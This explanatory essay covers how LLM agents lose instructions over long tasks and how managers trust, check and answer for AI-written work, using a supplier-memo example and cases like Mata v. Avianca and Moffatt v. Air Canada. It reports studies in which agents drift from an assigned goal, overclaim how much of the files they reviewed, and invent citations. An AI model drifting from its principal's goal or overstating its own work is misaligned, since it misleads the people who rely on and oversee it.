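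Independence is the weaker assumption. The same model summarises the same wording each time, so a rule that survives one summary is more likely to survive the next. Suppose half of all sessions always keep the rule and the other half keep it with probability 0.9 at each compaction. The average survival probability is still 0.95 for one compaction, but for six it is (1 + 0.53)/2, or about 0.77. The program-rebuilding benchmark also suggests that losses are not independent. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 out of three rules, so each rule survived with a probability of about 0.69. If losses were independent at that rate, under 3% of the rules would remain after ten compactions, but about 36% were still in the tenth summary. This comparison is rough because not every run reached ten compactions.

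Losing detail in one summary can also make further loss more likely. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the previous one. If Tuesday's summary turns "at most 30 days" into "prompt delivery", Wednesday's summary cannot restore the number and is more likely to drop the requirement altogether, because it now reads as a vague preference rather than a limit. The agent can still recover the limit by rereading the purchasing policy, or if the analyst mentions it again.

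Losing the rule matters when an offer that exceeds the time limit is the most attractive on everything else. If B has the best terms anyway, the agent will still recommend B in the memo, and B's 26 days are within the limit.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Real requests are often incomplete at first. The analyst might ask which supplier is best, mention the budget in the next message and the 30-day rule in the fourth. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects answers by splitting each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as coding, database queries and school maths, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

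One problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours, which is 60 divided by 20.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given in full. With all the pieces listed in one message, the models achieved 95% of the original score, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, so an analyst who had seen the model do a task well had less reason to expect it to do so again. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions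 and then rely on those first attempts. A recap of all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved with the full instruction.

Those models are old by now, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third and then levelled off. Some of that drop may come from harder follow-up questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the problem in systems that look up documents, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-message performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training can largely close the gap, at least with a simulated user who cooperates and never changes their mind, but real purchasing managers don't always behave that way.

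### The model's own text as evidence

A model builds on its own earlier text, which is useful when that text is right. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the danger as an inequality. With U for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier replies,

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

on average, when the user reveals a task bit by bit. The replies contain early interpretations of the task, and these can go on steering the answer after the user has supplied the facts that correct them.

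Huang and colleagues looked for errors carried over from earlier replies in 150 real chat conversations, with GPT-5.2 writing the replies. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one. An automated judge found carry-over in 14.3% of the turns and 39.3% of the conversations. For the three most common types, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is close to what one would expect, since a mistake that is no longer in the history can't carry over from it.

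They also found that one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often served at least as well as the full text. Dropping old material can therefore fix one problem while causing another. A summary helps the agent if it drops Tuesday's mistaken assumption about supplier A but keeps the 30-day rule, so the software has to distinguish the two in advance.

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's earlier errors lead to later ones. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though accuracy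 here meant only getting the new addition right. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned before answering. In a separate test, GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Reasoning gives less protection when the history contains a questionable direction rather than wrong sums. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, built on *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of how agents depart from an assigned goal. Their agents managed a simulated fund whose instructions were to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed them to favour low emissions. Drift was measurable as

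0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total

which gives 0 for perfect adherence and 1 for complete reversal. With 80% of the money in line with the goal and 20% against it, drift is 0.2.

Over 30 steps, all the newer models showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. A company could easily create the same conditions by having a cheap model start a comparison and a better one finish it. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models correctly identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old holdings in place. They still had the instruction, so forgetting doesn't explain this drift.

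### Delegated editing

The agent's comparison table also carries earlier work into later sessions, so errors in it persist even if every session starts afresh. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this on real documents from 52 fields, using edits that a model can undo. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original. Each edit ran in a new session, so forgetting within a context cannot explain the results.

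After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content by the researchers' measure, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These scores are averages that include unusual formats such as music notation and textile patterns. Python code was the exception, with 17 of 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. The four models tested with basic tools for reading files and running code did slightly worse with them than without. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and the figures will soon be out of date, since GPT-4o, about 16 months older than GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7%.

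The averages fall smoothly, but in individual runs most of the damage came in sudden drops. A model would get several round trips nearly right and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Such failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. An analyst who finds a table perfect after two edits therefore has little evidence that it will still be correct after twenty.

Programming conversations have a similar problem. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) added requirements over eight turns and found that, depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost previously correct behaviour, which later turns rarely restored.

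### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it needn't. At each turn, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next tokens differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in distance = a + b × current distance

If b is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance settles around −a/b, which is 20 when a = 2 and b = −0.1. In the tests with three open models, the distance leveled off instead of growing without limit. Reminding the models of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model.

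This is good evidence against inevitable decline, but only over conversations of about ten turns. Two different models also assign different probabilities from the first turn, so part of the distance between them isn't caused by drift. A stable level can also be a bad one. For example, if the agent settles on "about a month" as its delivery limit, its work may stay consistent with that limit for the rest of the week.

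Very long tasks show a less regular pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went off course in some and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

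### Why the memo shows no trace

If the 30-day rule has dropped out of the context window by Friday, the remaining text still includes prices, warranties and a half-finished comparison, which is enough for the model to write a fluent recommendation. Nothing in that text shows that a rule is missing. *The Missing Boundary* notes that a summary can omit a prohibition and still seem coherent, because describing progress doesn't require mentioning the prohibition. Drift is just as hard to spot, because each step is consistent with the one before it and the memo is consistent with the last step.

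Some software does tell the agent that compaction has occurred. According to *Wait...what was I doing?*, the coding tool Claude Code tells the agent that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript. That notice goes into the agent's context, so a manager who receives only the memo won't know about it unless the analyst mentions it.

The memo may even make the agent's work seem more thorough than it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared how much of the files agents had read with the coverage their reviews implied. Agents that delegated work to sub-agents covered more of the files, but when coverage was incomplete, the reviews could still mislead readers about it.

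Better models can make the damage less visible. In the delegated-editing experiments, weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A manager would probably notice an empty cell in the comparison table, but a cell that gives A's delivery time as 24 days instead of 34 looks like all the others. If the memo gave the correct 34 days, a manager who knew the rule would notice the problem at once, but an agent that has lost the rule has little reason to include the delivery time.

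## Trust: why coherent answers are accepted and when trust is lost

A manager who receives the supplier memo can approve it, check it or send it back. Her choice depends on how much she trusts the model and the analyst who used it. People often accept a model's text readily but think less of the colleague who relied on it.

The usual definitions go back to John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, whatever one believes about its source. A manager who doubts the memo but signs it because the order must go out on Thursday relies on it without trusting it. Trustworthiness is how dependably the system does the task at hand. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with that dependability.

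If 90 of 100 memos are correct and the manager is 90% confident in every one, her trust matches the overall record but doesn't help her find the ten bad memos. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also want trust to be specific, so that a manager might accept the model's summary of a warranty clause but still look up every delivery time.

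Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish two decisions to rely on AI. In delegation, someone lets the AI act before seeing any output. In adoption, they decide what to do with a suggestion they can read. An analyst who leaves an agent to work on three offers for a week has delegated, while the manager who reads the resulting memo decides whether to adopt it. A well-written memo can directly influence only the manager's decision, though a series of them will probably make the analyst delegate more.

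### Too much and too little trust in the same company

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey by the workplace research firm Charter of 5,002 full-time US desk workers who use AI in their jobs. About a third of managers and executives trusted AI more than their own judgment for decisions at work, compared with 16.3% of non-managers. Executives were also more than twice as likely to believe AI over a colleague who knows the subject.

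Preferring a model's judgment to one's own is sensible if the model is better at the question, so these answers alone don't prove over-reliance. The survey also found that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted, which is harder to excuse. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, attributes the difference to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. Better calibrating their trust wouldn't stop this, because they already doubt the outputs.

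Elliott also thinks the kind of work matters, because leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI does well, while workers deal with specifics, where its shortcomings are easier to see. If he is right, the analyst who has opened B's offer is more likely to notice the model's errors than the manager who reads one page about the offer, and the manager will conclude from her experience that the tool is more reliable than it is.

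Many people in the same companies distrust AI. Batchelder cites a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 by Gallup and two partners, in which 69% of those with jobs said they trust work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. Only 3% most trusted work produced entirely by AI. Yet 51% of the whole sample used generative AI at least weekly. An older survey also found that people use AI despite distrusting it. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that most employees used AI regularly and admitted that they didn't fact-check its results first.

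People can also trust a machine less than its decisions deserve. In studies described by the HKUST Business Review, workers trusted AI managers much less than human managers who made the same decisions. According to the article, trust depends on ability, integrity and benevolence. A purchasing memo mainly calls for trust in the AI's ability, which may be why people who would hate an AI boss are happy to accept an AI-generated table of suppliers.

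### Why good prose is convincing

Before LLMs, a manager had some reason to take a well-organised memo as a sign of careful work, because writing one took effort. In an invented department, half of all supplier comparisons are careful. Careful ones lead to a polished memo 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. The probability that a polished memo rests on careful work is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

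Now everyone gets an LLM, and 95% of memos are polished whether or not anyone compared the offers carefully. The same calculation now gives a 50% chance that a polished memo reflects a careful comparison, so polish is no longer useful evidence. If the manager goes on reading memos as she always has, she will be 80% confident when she should be 50% confident. Her mistake is understandable, because the habit served her well until LLMs made polished prose easy to produce.

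The reasons given in the memo add to this effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

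The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations so that their expressions of doubt matched the model's internal confidence. So the models had some usable information about which answers were unreliable, but their normal explanations didn't include it.

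*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. But participants relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

Both results make sense for the memo. A link to the page of B's offer that gives the delivery time lets the manager check a source the model didn't write. An inconsistency, such as 26 days in one paragraph and 36 in another, shows her that at least one figure is wrong. An ordinary explanation gives her neither a source to check nor a sign of error. A more capable model will probably write fewer visible contradictions, including in memos that are wrong.

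*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side, though it tested a different question, whether LLMs can estimate how far one member of a network should trust another, for example to find suspicious accounts in cryptocurrency markets. Wang, Sun and colleagues say that LLMs have the advantage of being able to set out an inference step by step, which makes the results easier to explain and fosters user acceptance. Most earlier machine-learning methods for this task give no reasons for their results, so an analyst may well prefer the LLM. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones. To show that explanations improve trust, a study has to show that people accept more of the good answers or fewer of the bad ones.

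### Who checks the answers

Surveys that ask people how often they check AI output differ less than their headlines suggest. In the Charter survey, 81% of executives and 71% of workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% of over 1,000 employed US adults said they review it rarely or only occasionally. The remaining 65% is close to the Charter figure for workers. Engineers may be more careful. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of over 400 engineering professionals and students verify outputs before relying on them.

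Two of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. Resume Now, the source of the 35%, makes an AI résumé builder, and Omni Calculator, the source of the engineers' figures, makes calculators. A larger weakness is that respondents decide for themselves what counts as checking. An analyst who rereads the memo for tone and one who opens all three offers can both truthfully say they reviewed it, but only the second would notice a wrong delivery time.

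For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's response into their work. These are self-reports, and the association doesn't establish whether confidence affects critical thinking or the reverse. Someone who has checked a tool many times and found it reliable could reasonably be confident in it and think less about each answer.

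The link with confidence in one's own abilities is more troubling, because it suggests that people check the model's answers best on the tasks where they need it least. Harjinder Gill, an organisational psychologist at the University of Guelph, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) that experienced people can see where AI has missed something, whereas someone who has never written a particular kind of report may not recognise its flaws. The article also covers a survey of 10,417 working adults by the AI company Use.ai, in which 56% said AI makes it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work and 37% said they had pretended to know something in the previous six months. An analyst who feels that risk is unlikely to tell the manager that they didn't understand the memo they forwarded.

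The ability to check answers might also decline over time. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a paper by Dirk Lindebaum and co-authors in the *Academy of Management Review*. They argue that managers who hand their thinking to generative AI lose chances to develop practical judgment, a process they call "epistemic de-skilling". The argument is theoretical and gives no rate of decline, but it suggests that reliance on AI could remove the skills needed to correct that reliance, since a manager who has stopped comparing offers herself will eventually be worse at spotting a bad comparison.

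### The cost of looking

Even someone who knows how to check may have little reason to. If a memo contains a serious error with probability e, a check catches such an error with probability d, and an undetected error costs L, a check that costs c is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

In an invented example, a serious error in a memo costs the company $3,000. Looking at the offers costs $15 of the manager's time and catches half of these errors. Checking therefore saves money whenever more than 1% of memos contain a serious error. At an error rate of 2%, each check costs $15 and saves $30 on average. But the manager will catch only one error in every 100 checks, and the other 99 will feel like wasted effort.

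As models improve, the person checking their output finds even fewer errors. According to research reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. An organisation may then rationally delay adopting a better system, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. The inequality explains part of this, since a lower error rate reduces the benefit of each check but not the effort of reading three offers.

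The effort of checking is also hard to predict. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls it the "verification burden". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports her point that people generally know when they have finished writing something, but are much less sure when they have checked enough. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Wilkins concludes that the burden cancels out AI's usefulness at work, which is more than Feigh's argument can support. Whether checking uses up the time saved depends on the task, and comparing an offer with the 30-day rule takes only a minute.

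The inequality does not reflect that the analyst loses the time spent checking, while the company bears most of the loss if the memo is wrong. An employer that counts finished memos and never asks about checks therefore rewards analysts for accepting the model's answers without checking them.

### How radiologists dealt with unexplained results

Opacity can leave users uncertain rather than over-reliant. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without underlying reasons, which left the radiologists more uncertain than before.

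Only one of the three hospital departments consistently took the AI's results into account in its final judgments. Its radiologists put effort into working out how the tool's results related to what they themselves knew and saw, which the researchers call AI interrogation practices. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not incorporate the results into their decisions.

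These were specialised diagnostic tools from before the current generation of LLMs. The radiologists had already formed their own opinions from the images, so they could see when the tool disagreed with them. They could also see that it gave no reasons. The manager, by contrast, receives the memo before she has any opinion about the suppliers, and the memo includes an explanation. She would probably ask why if it said only "B", but three fluent paragraphs about price and delivery make it seem that someone has already answered that question.

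People can also abandon a tool too quickly after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, errors included, were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. So a manager might trust the memos too much until supplier B delivers late, then refuse to read another one. One error in 60 checked memos is a reason to find out what kind of error it was, but it is only weak evidence against using the model for anything else.

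### When the manager learns that the analyst used AI

A study in *The Leadership Quarterly* by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues examined what happens to trust in the employee, rather than trust in the model's answer. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's design in detail.

The researchers first recruited people to act as subordinates, write a social media post however they liked and report how many minutes it had taken. A commercial detection tool then classified each post as the subordinate's own, LLM-generated or plagiarised. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw this classification but not the post. Each supervisor could accept the reported time or pay a fee to check it.

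The supervisor's choice to rely on a report or verify it affected real payments. A supervisor earned $1.50 by relying on an honest report, nothing by relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 by paying to verify. The subordinate earned $0.75 for an honest report but could earn up to $1.50 if the supervisor relied on an exaggerated one.

In the first study, 392 full-time managers judged whether a subordinate had truthfully reported their hours. The predicted probability of relying on the report was 68% when the subordinate had written the post, 24% when an LLM had written it, and 11% when the subordinate had plagiarized it. Some press coverage says only that managers were asked whether they trusted an employee's "report", which makes it sound as if they were judging a piece of work.

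The payoffs also affect how to read the size of the drop. Relying on the report earns $1.50 if it is honest and nothing if it is not, while verifying earns a certain $1.00. Relying therefore earns more on average only when the supervisor puts the chance of honesty above two-thirds. A supervisor whose estimate falls from 70% to 60% should switch from relying to verifying, so a fairly small loss of trust can produce a large change in behaviour when many supervisors start near the threshold. The loss of trust was still real, since it also appeared on standard survey measures and remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the supervisors thought the subordinate was.

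The penalty persisted when the task was less important and when the supervisors used AI themselves. Avi Blizovsky, writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026), adds that it occurred even where the organisation permitted AI, and that the sixth study took place outside the laboratory, with academic advisers assessing real work by graduate students. Only a policy that explicitly encouraged AI use reduced the penalty to a statistically insignificant level. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty holds even in workplaces that encourage AI, which conflicts with both other accounts. The remaining penalty may still be above zero, but the study gives no good reason to say that encouragement makes no difference.

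### The price of admitting it

In Meyers and Bigman's games, a detector exposed the subordinates, but voluntary disclosure also reduces trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a later paper with Schilke as corresponding author, attributes the effect of disclosure to legitimacy. When people learn that AI was used, they begin to doubt whether this was a proper way to do the work.

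Managers can also lose trust by using AI, even when it improves how their writing is judged. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports on a study of 1,100 professionals, which found that AI makes managers' emails look more professional but that regular use can undermine employees' trust. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* gives figures that appear to come from the same research: 83% of respondents rated managers as sincere when AI had helped a little with an email, compared with 40% when it had helped a lot. Respondents minded AI's help less when the email was purely factual.

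Workers nonetheless say they want to be told. In another Resume Now survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, 51% chose "always" when asked about disclosing AI use and only 9% chose "never" or thought it unnecessary. An employee who knows both facts has a simple calculation to make. If disclosure costs D in lost trust, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is q, keeping quiet is cheaper whenever

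q < D / E

Suppose exposure of LLM use reduces trust in a manager twice as much as disclosure does. The manager then loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below one half, which it probably is for a memo that reads like any other.

Many employees stay silent about their AI use. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 US workers for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, described in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, found that mistrust of the employer makes people less open about their AI use. A manager who reacts badly to one admission may therefore hear no others and know less about how her department produces its memos.

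### Workslop

Some managers have had bad experiences with AI-written work. In *Harvard Business Review*, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients reported spending almost two hours on each instance. About half thought the sender less capable and reliable afterwards, and 42% thought them less trustworthy.

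Workslop moves effort from the sender to the reader. An analyst can save an afternoon by pasting three suppliers' offers into a model and forwarding the resulting memo, but if the memo leaves out which supplier meets the delivery rule, the manager has to spend time finding out. Tangermann mentions the head of a recruiting company who received so many AI-written Slack messages from her staff that she banned using AI to write internal communication.

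The survey counts only the workslop that recipients recognise, so it misses any that fools them. A vague memo annoys the manager and lowers her respect for the analyst, but she may compliment the analyst on a precise memo that gives the wrong delivery time.

### Is the loss of trust a bias?

Bigman says that an employee may produce better work with AI "yet still lose their manager's trust simply because AI was involved". This sounds like prejudice, and may partly be, but a manager who learns that an LLM wrote a memo has also learned something relevant to whether to trust it.

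In the invented department above, polish raised the manager's confidence from 50% to 80%. Once she knows that an LLM supplied the polish, her confidence should return to 50%. The analyst will experience this as a loss of trust, but the manager has only removed confidence that the polish didn't justify. To go below 50%, she would need a reason to think that people who use LLMs are more careless than average.

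This can't explain the result in Meyers and Bigman's games, where the supervisors never saw any prose. They may have reasoned that a person who produced a post in two minutes has more room to exaggerate their hours than one who spent half an hour on it. Their distrust was a bias if people who used an LLM reported their time as truthfully as those who didn't, but if they exaggerated more often, the extra checks were worth the money.

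The effect of company policy fits the view that supervisors were inferring character from AI use. Where the employer encourages AI, conscientious people use it too, so using it reveals little about a person's character. The effect fits the legitimacy explanation just as well, because such a policy also makes using AI proper. Other findings look more like prejudice. Supervisors who used AI themselves still penalised its use, though they should know from their own experience that an honest person can use it. According to Digital Watch, employees judged their supervisors' AI use more harshly than their own, even when the amount of help was the same.

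The most important thing the manager doesn't know about the supplier memo is how it was checked. One analyst may have used an LLM and then compared every delivery time with the offers, while another wrote the memo without one, from memory. A manager who rates people lower for using AI will trust the second analyst more, although the first gives her better grounds for approving the purchase. She could find out how each analyst checked the memo by asking which offers they had opened.

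## Who answers for a result that no one can reconstruct

If supplier B delivers late and the company loses a customer because of it, several people may have to answer for the memo. The analyst is responsible for how they used the tool, including pasting in the current offers and following the company's rules on confidential data. Whoever signs the memo is responsible for its content. The model's developer is responsible for the tool's design, including how often the model invents facts, and for what the developer tells customers about that.

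Opacity makes little difference to the analyst's responsibility, because the logs or the analyst can usually show what went into the prompt. It makes more difference to the developer's, because its engineers can't trace an answer through the weights either. But a court can still assess the model's design. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American judges often follow 1998 guidance that bases liability for a design defect on weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, much as in negligence. If a court treats an LLM as a product, test results and known error rates are relevant evidence, even when nobody can explain how the model produced a particular memo.

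Responsibility for content is the hardest kind to fulfill, because a manager who signs a memo written by an LLM vouches for steps that nobody can retrace. She may have other good evidence that the memo is right, but her signature doesn't show whether she does.

### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations signed a contract worth about A$440,000 with the consulting firm Deloitte. In July 2025, the department published the resulting report on the targeted compliance framework, a system of penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media.

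An outsider found the errors, which neither Deloitte nor the department's staff had caught. In an email on DEWR's website, a deputy secretary forwards a media enquiry to Deloitte and asks for a response by the end of the day. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the corrected version. CFO Dive puts the refund at over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department therefore bore most of the cost of the faulty report.

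Business Insider's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund* adds that the corrected report disclosed the use of GPT-4o, which the July version had not mentioned. Although the department had licensed and hosted the tools used to access it, Deloitte had to repay money over references it had put its name to.

Somebody needed to look up the papers in a library catalogue and search the judgment for the quotation, and seeing GPT-4o's derivation would not have helped much. Checking 150 references at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, a small part of a contract this size.

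### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for the cases it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in 2023, one lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases, several of which did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The colleague was in much the same position as a manager who signs an analyst's memo, and he could have avoided the fine by looking up the cases in a legal database.

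Courts have found many more invented citations since then. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is about five additions a day. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

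Specialised research tools reduce the problem without removing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve documents before answering, and gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, as an example. It also mentions a change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can meet that requirement without knowing how the model works, but still has to read the cases to know whether they support the argument.

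### A company and its chatbot

A company may also have to answer for text that no employee has signed or read. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in that answer stated the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline then refused a partial refund.

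To win *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of these requirements concerns how the chatbot produced its answer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program it was. It may not have been an LLM, since Moffatt used it in November 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

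The tribunal took the airline's argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. A German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026, when it found Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves, but the court treated them as an expression of Google's own business.

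Air Canada could have found the error by asking the chatbot about refunds and comparing the answer with its policy. With an LLM, one correct answer would be weaker evidence, because the next customer might word the question differently and get a different answer.

Checking the output would have been enough to catch the error in all these cases. But such cases also come to light most easily, because Rudge, the lawyers' opponents and Moffatt could each compare a statement with a source and see that it was false. If a model recommends supplier B because of a remark about the purchasing director's preferences, the memo may contain no false statement, and the suppliers who lost may never learn that they have grounds to complain.

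### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Its main rules on information and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists two groups of these: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI embedded in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the position is this:

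| Article | Main requirement | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output | Same as Article 13 |
| 26 | Deployers assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | Same as Article 13 |
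| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

These articles do not require a manager to retrace a model's steps. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output with the tools available, decide not to use it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers' duties neglects the context in which people use a system, and question whether awareness is enough. Their doubt seems reasonable, since some executives in the Charter survey were aware of the problem and still used outputs they didn't believe.

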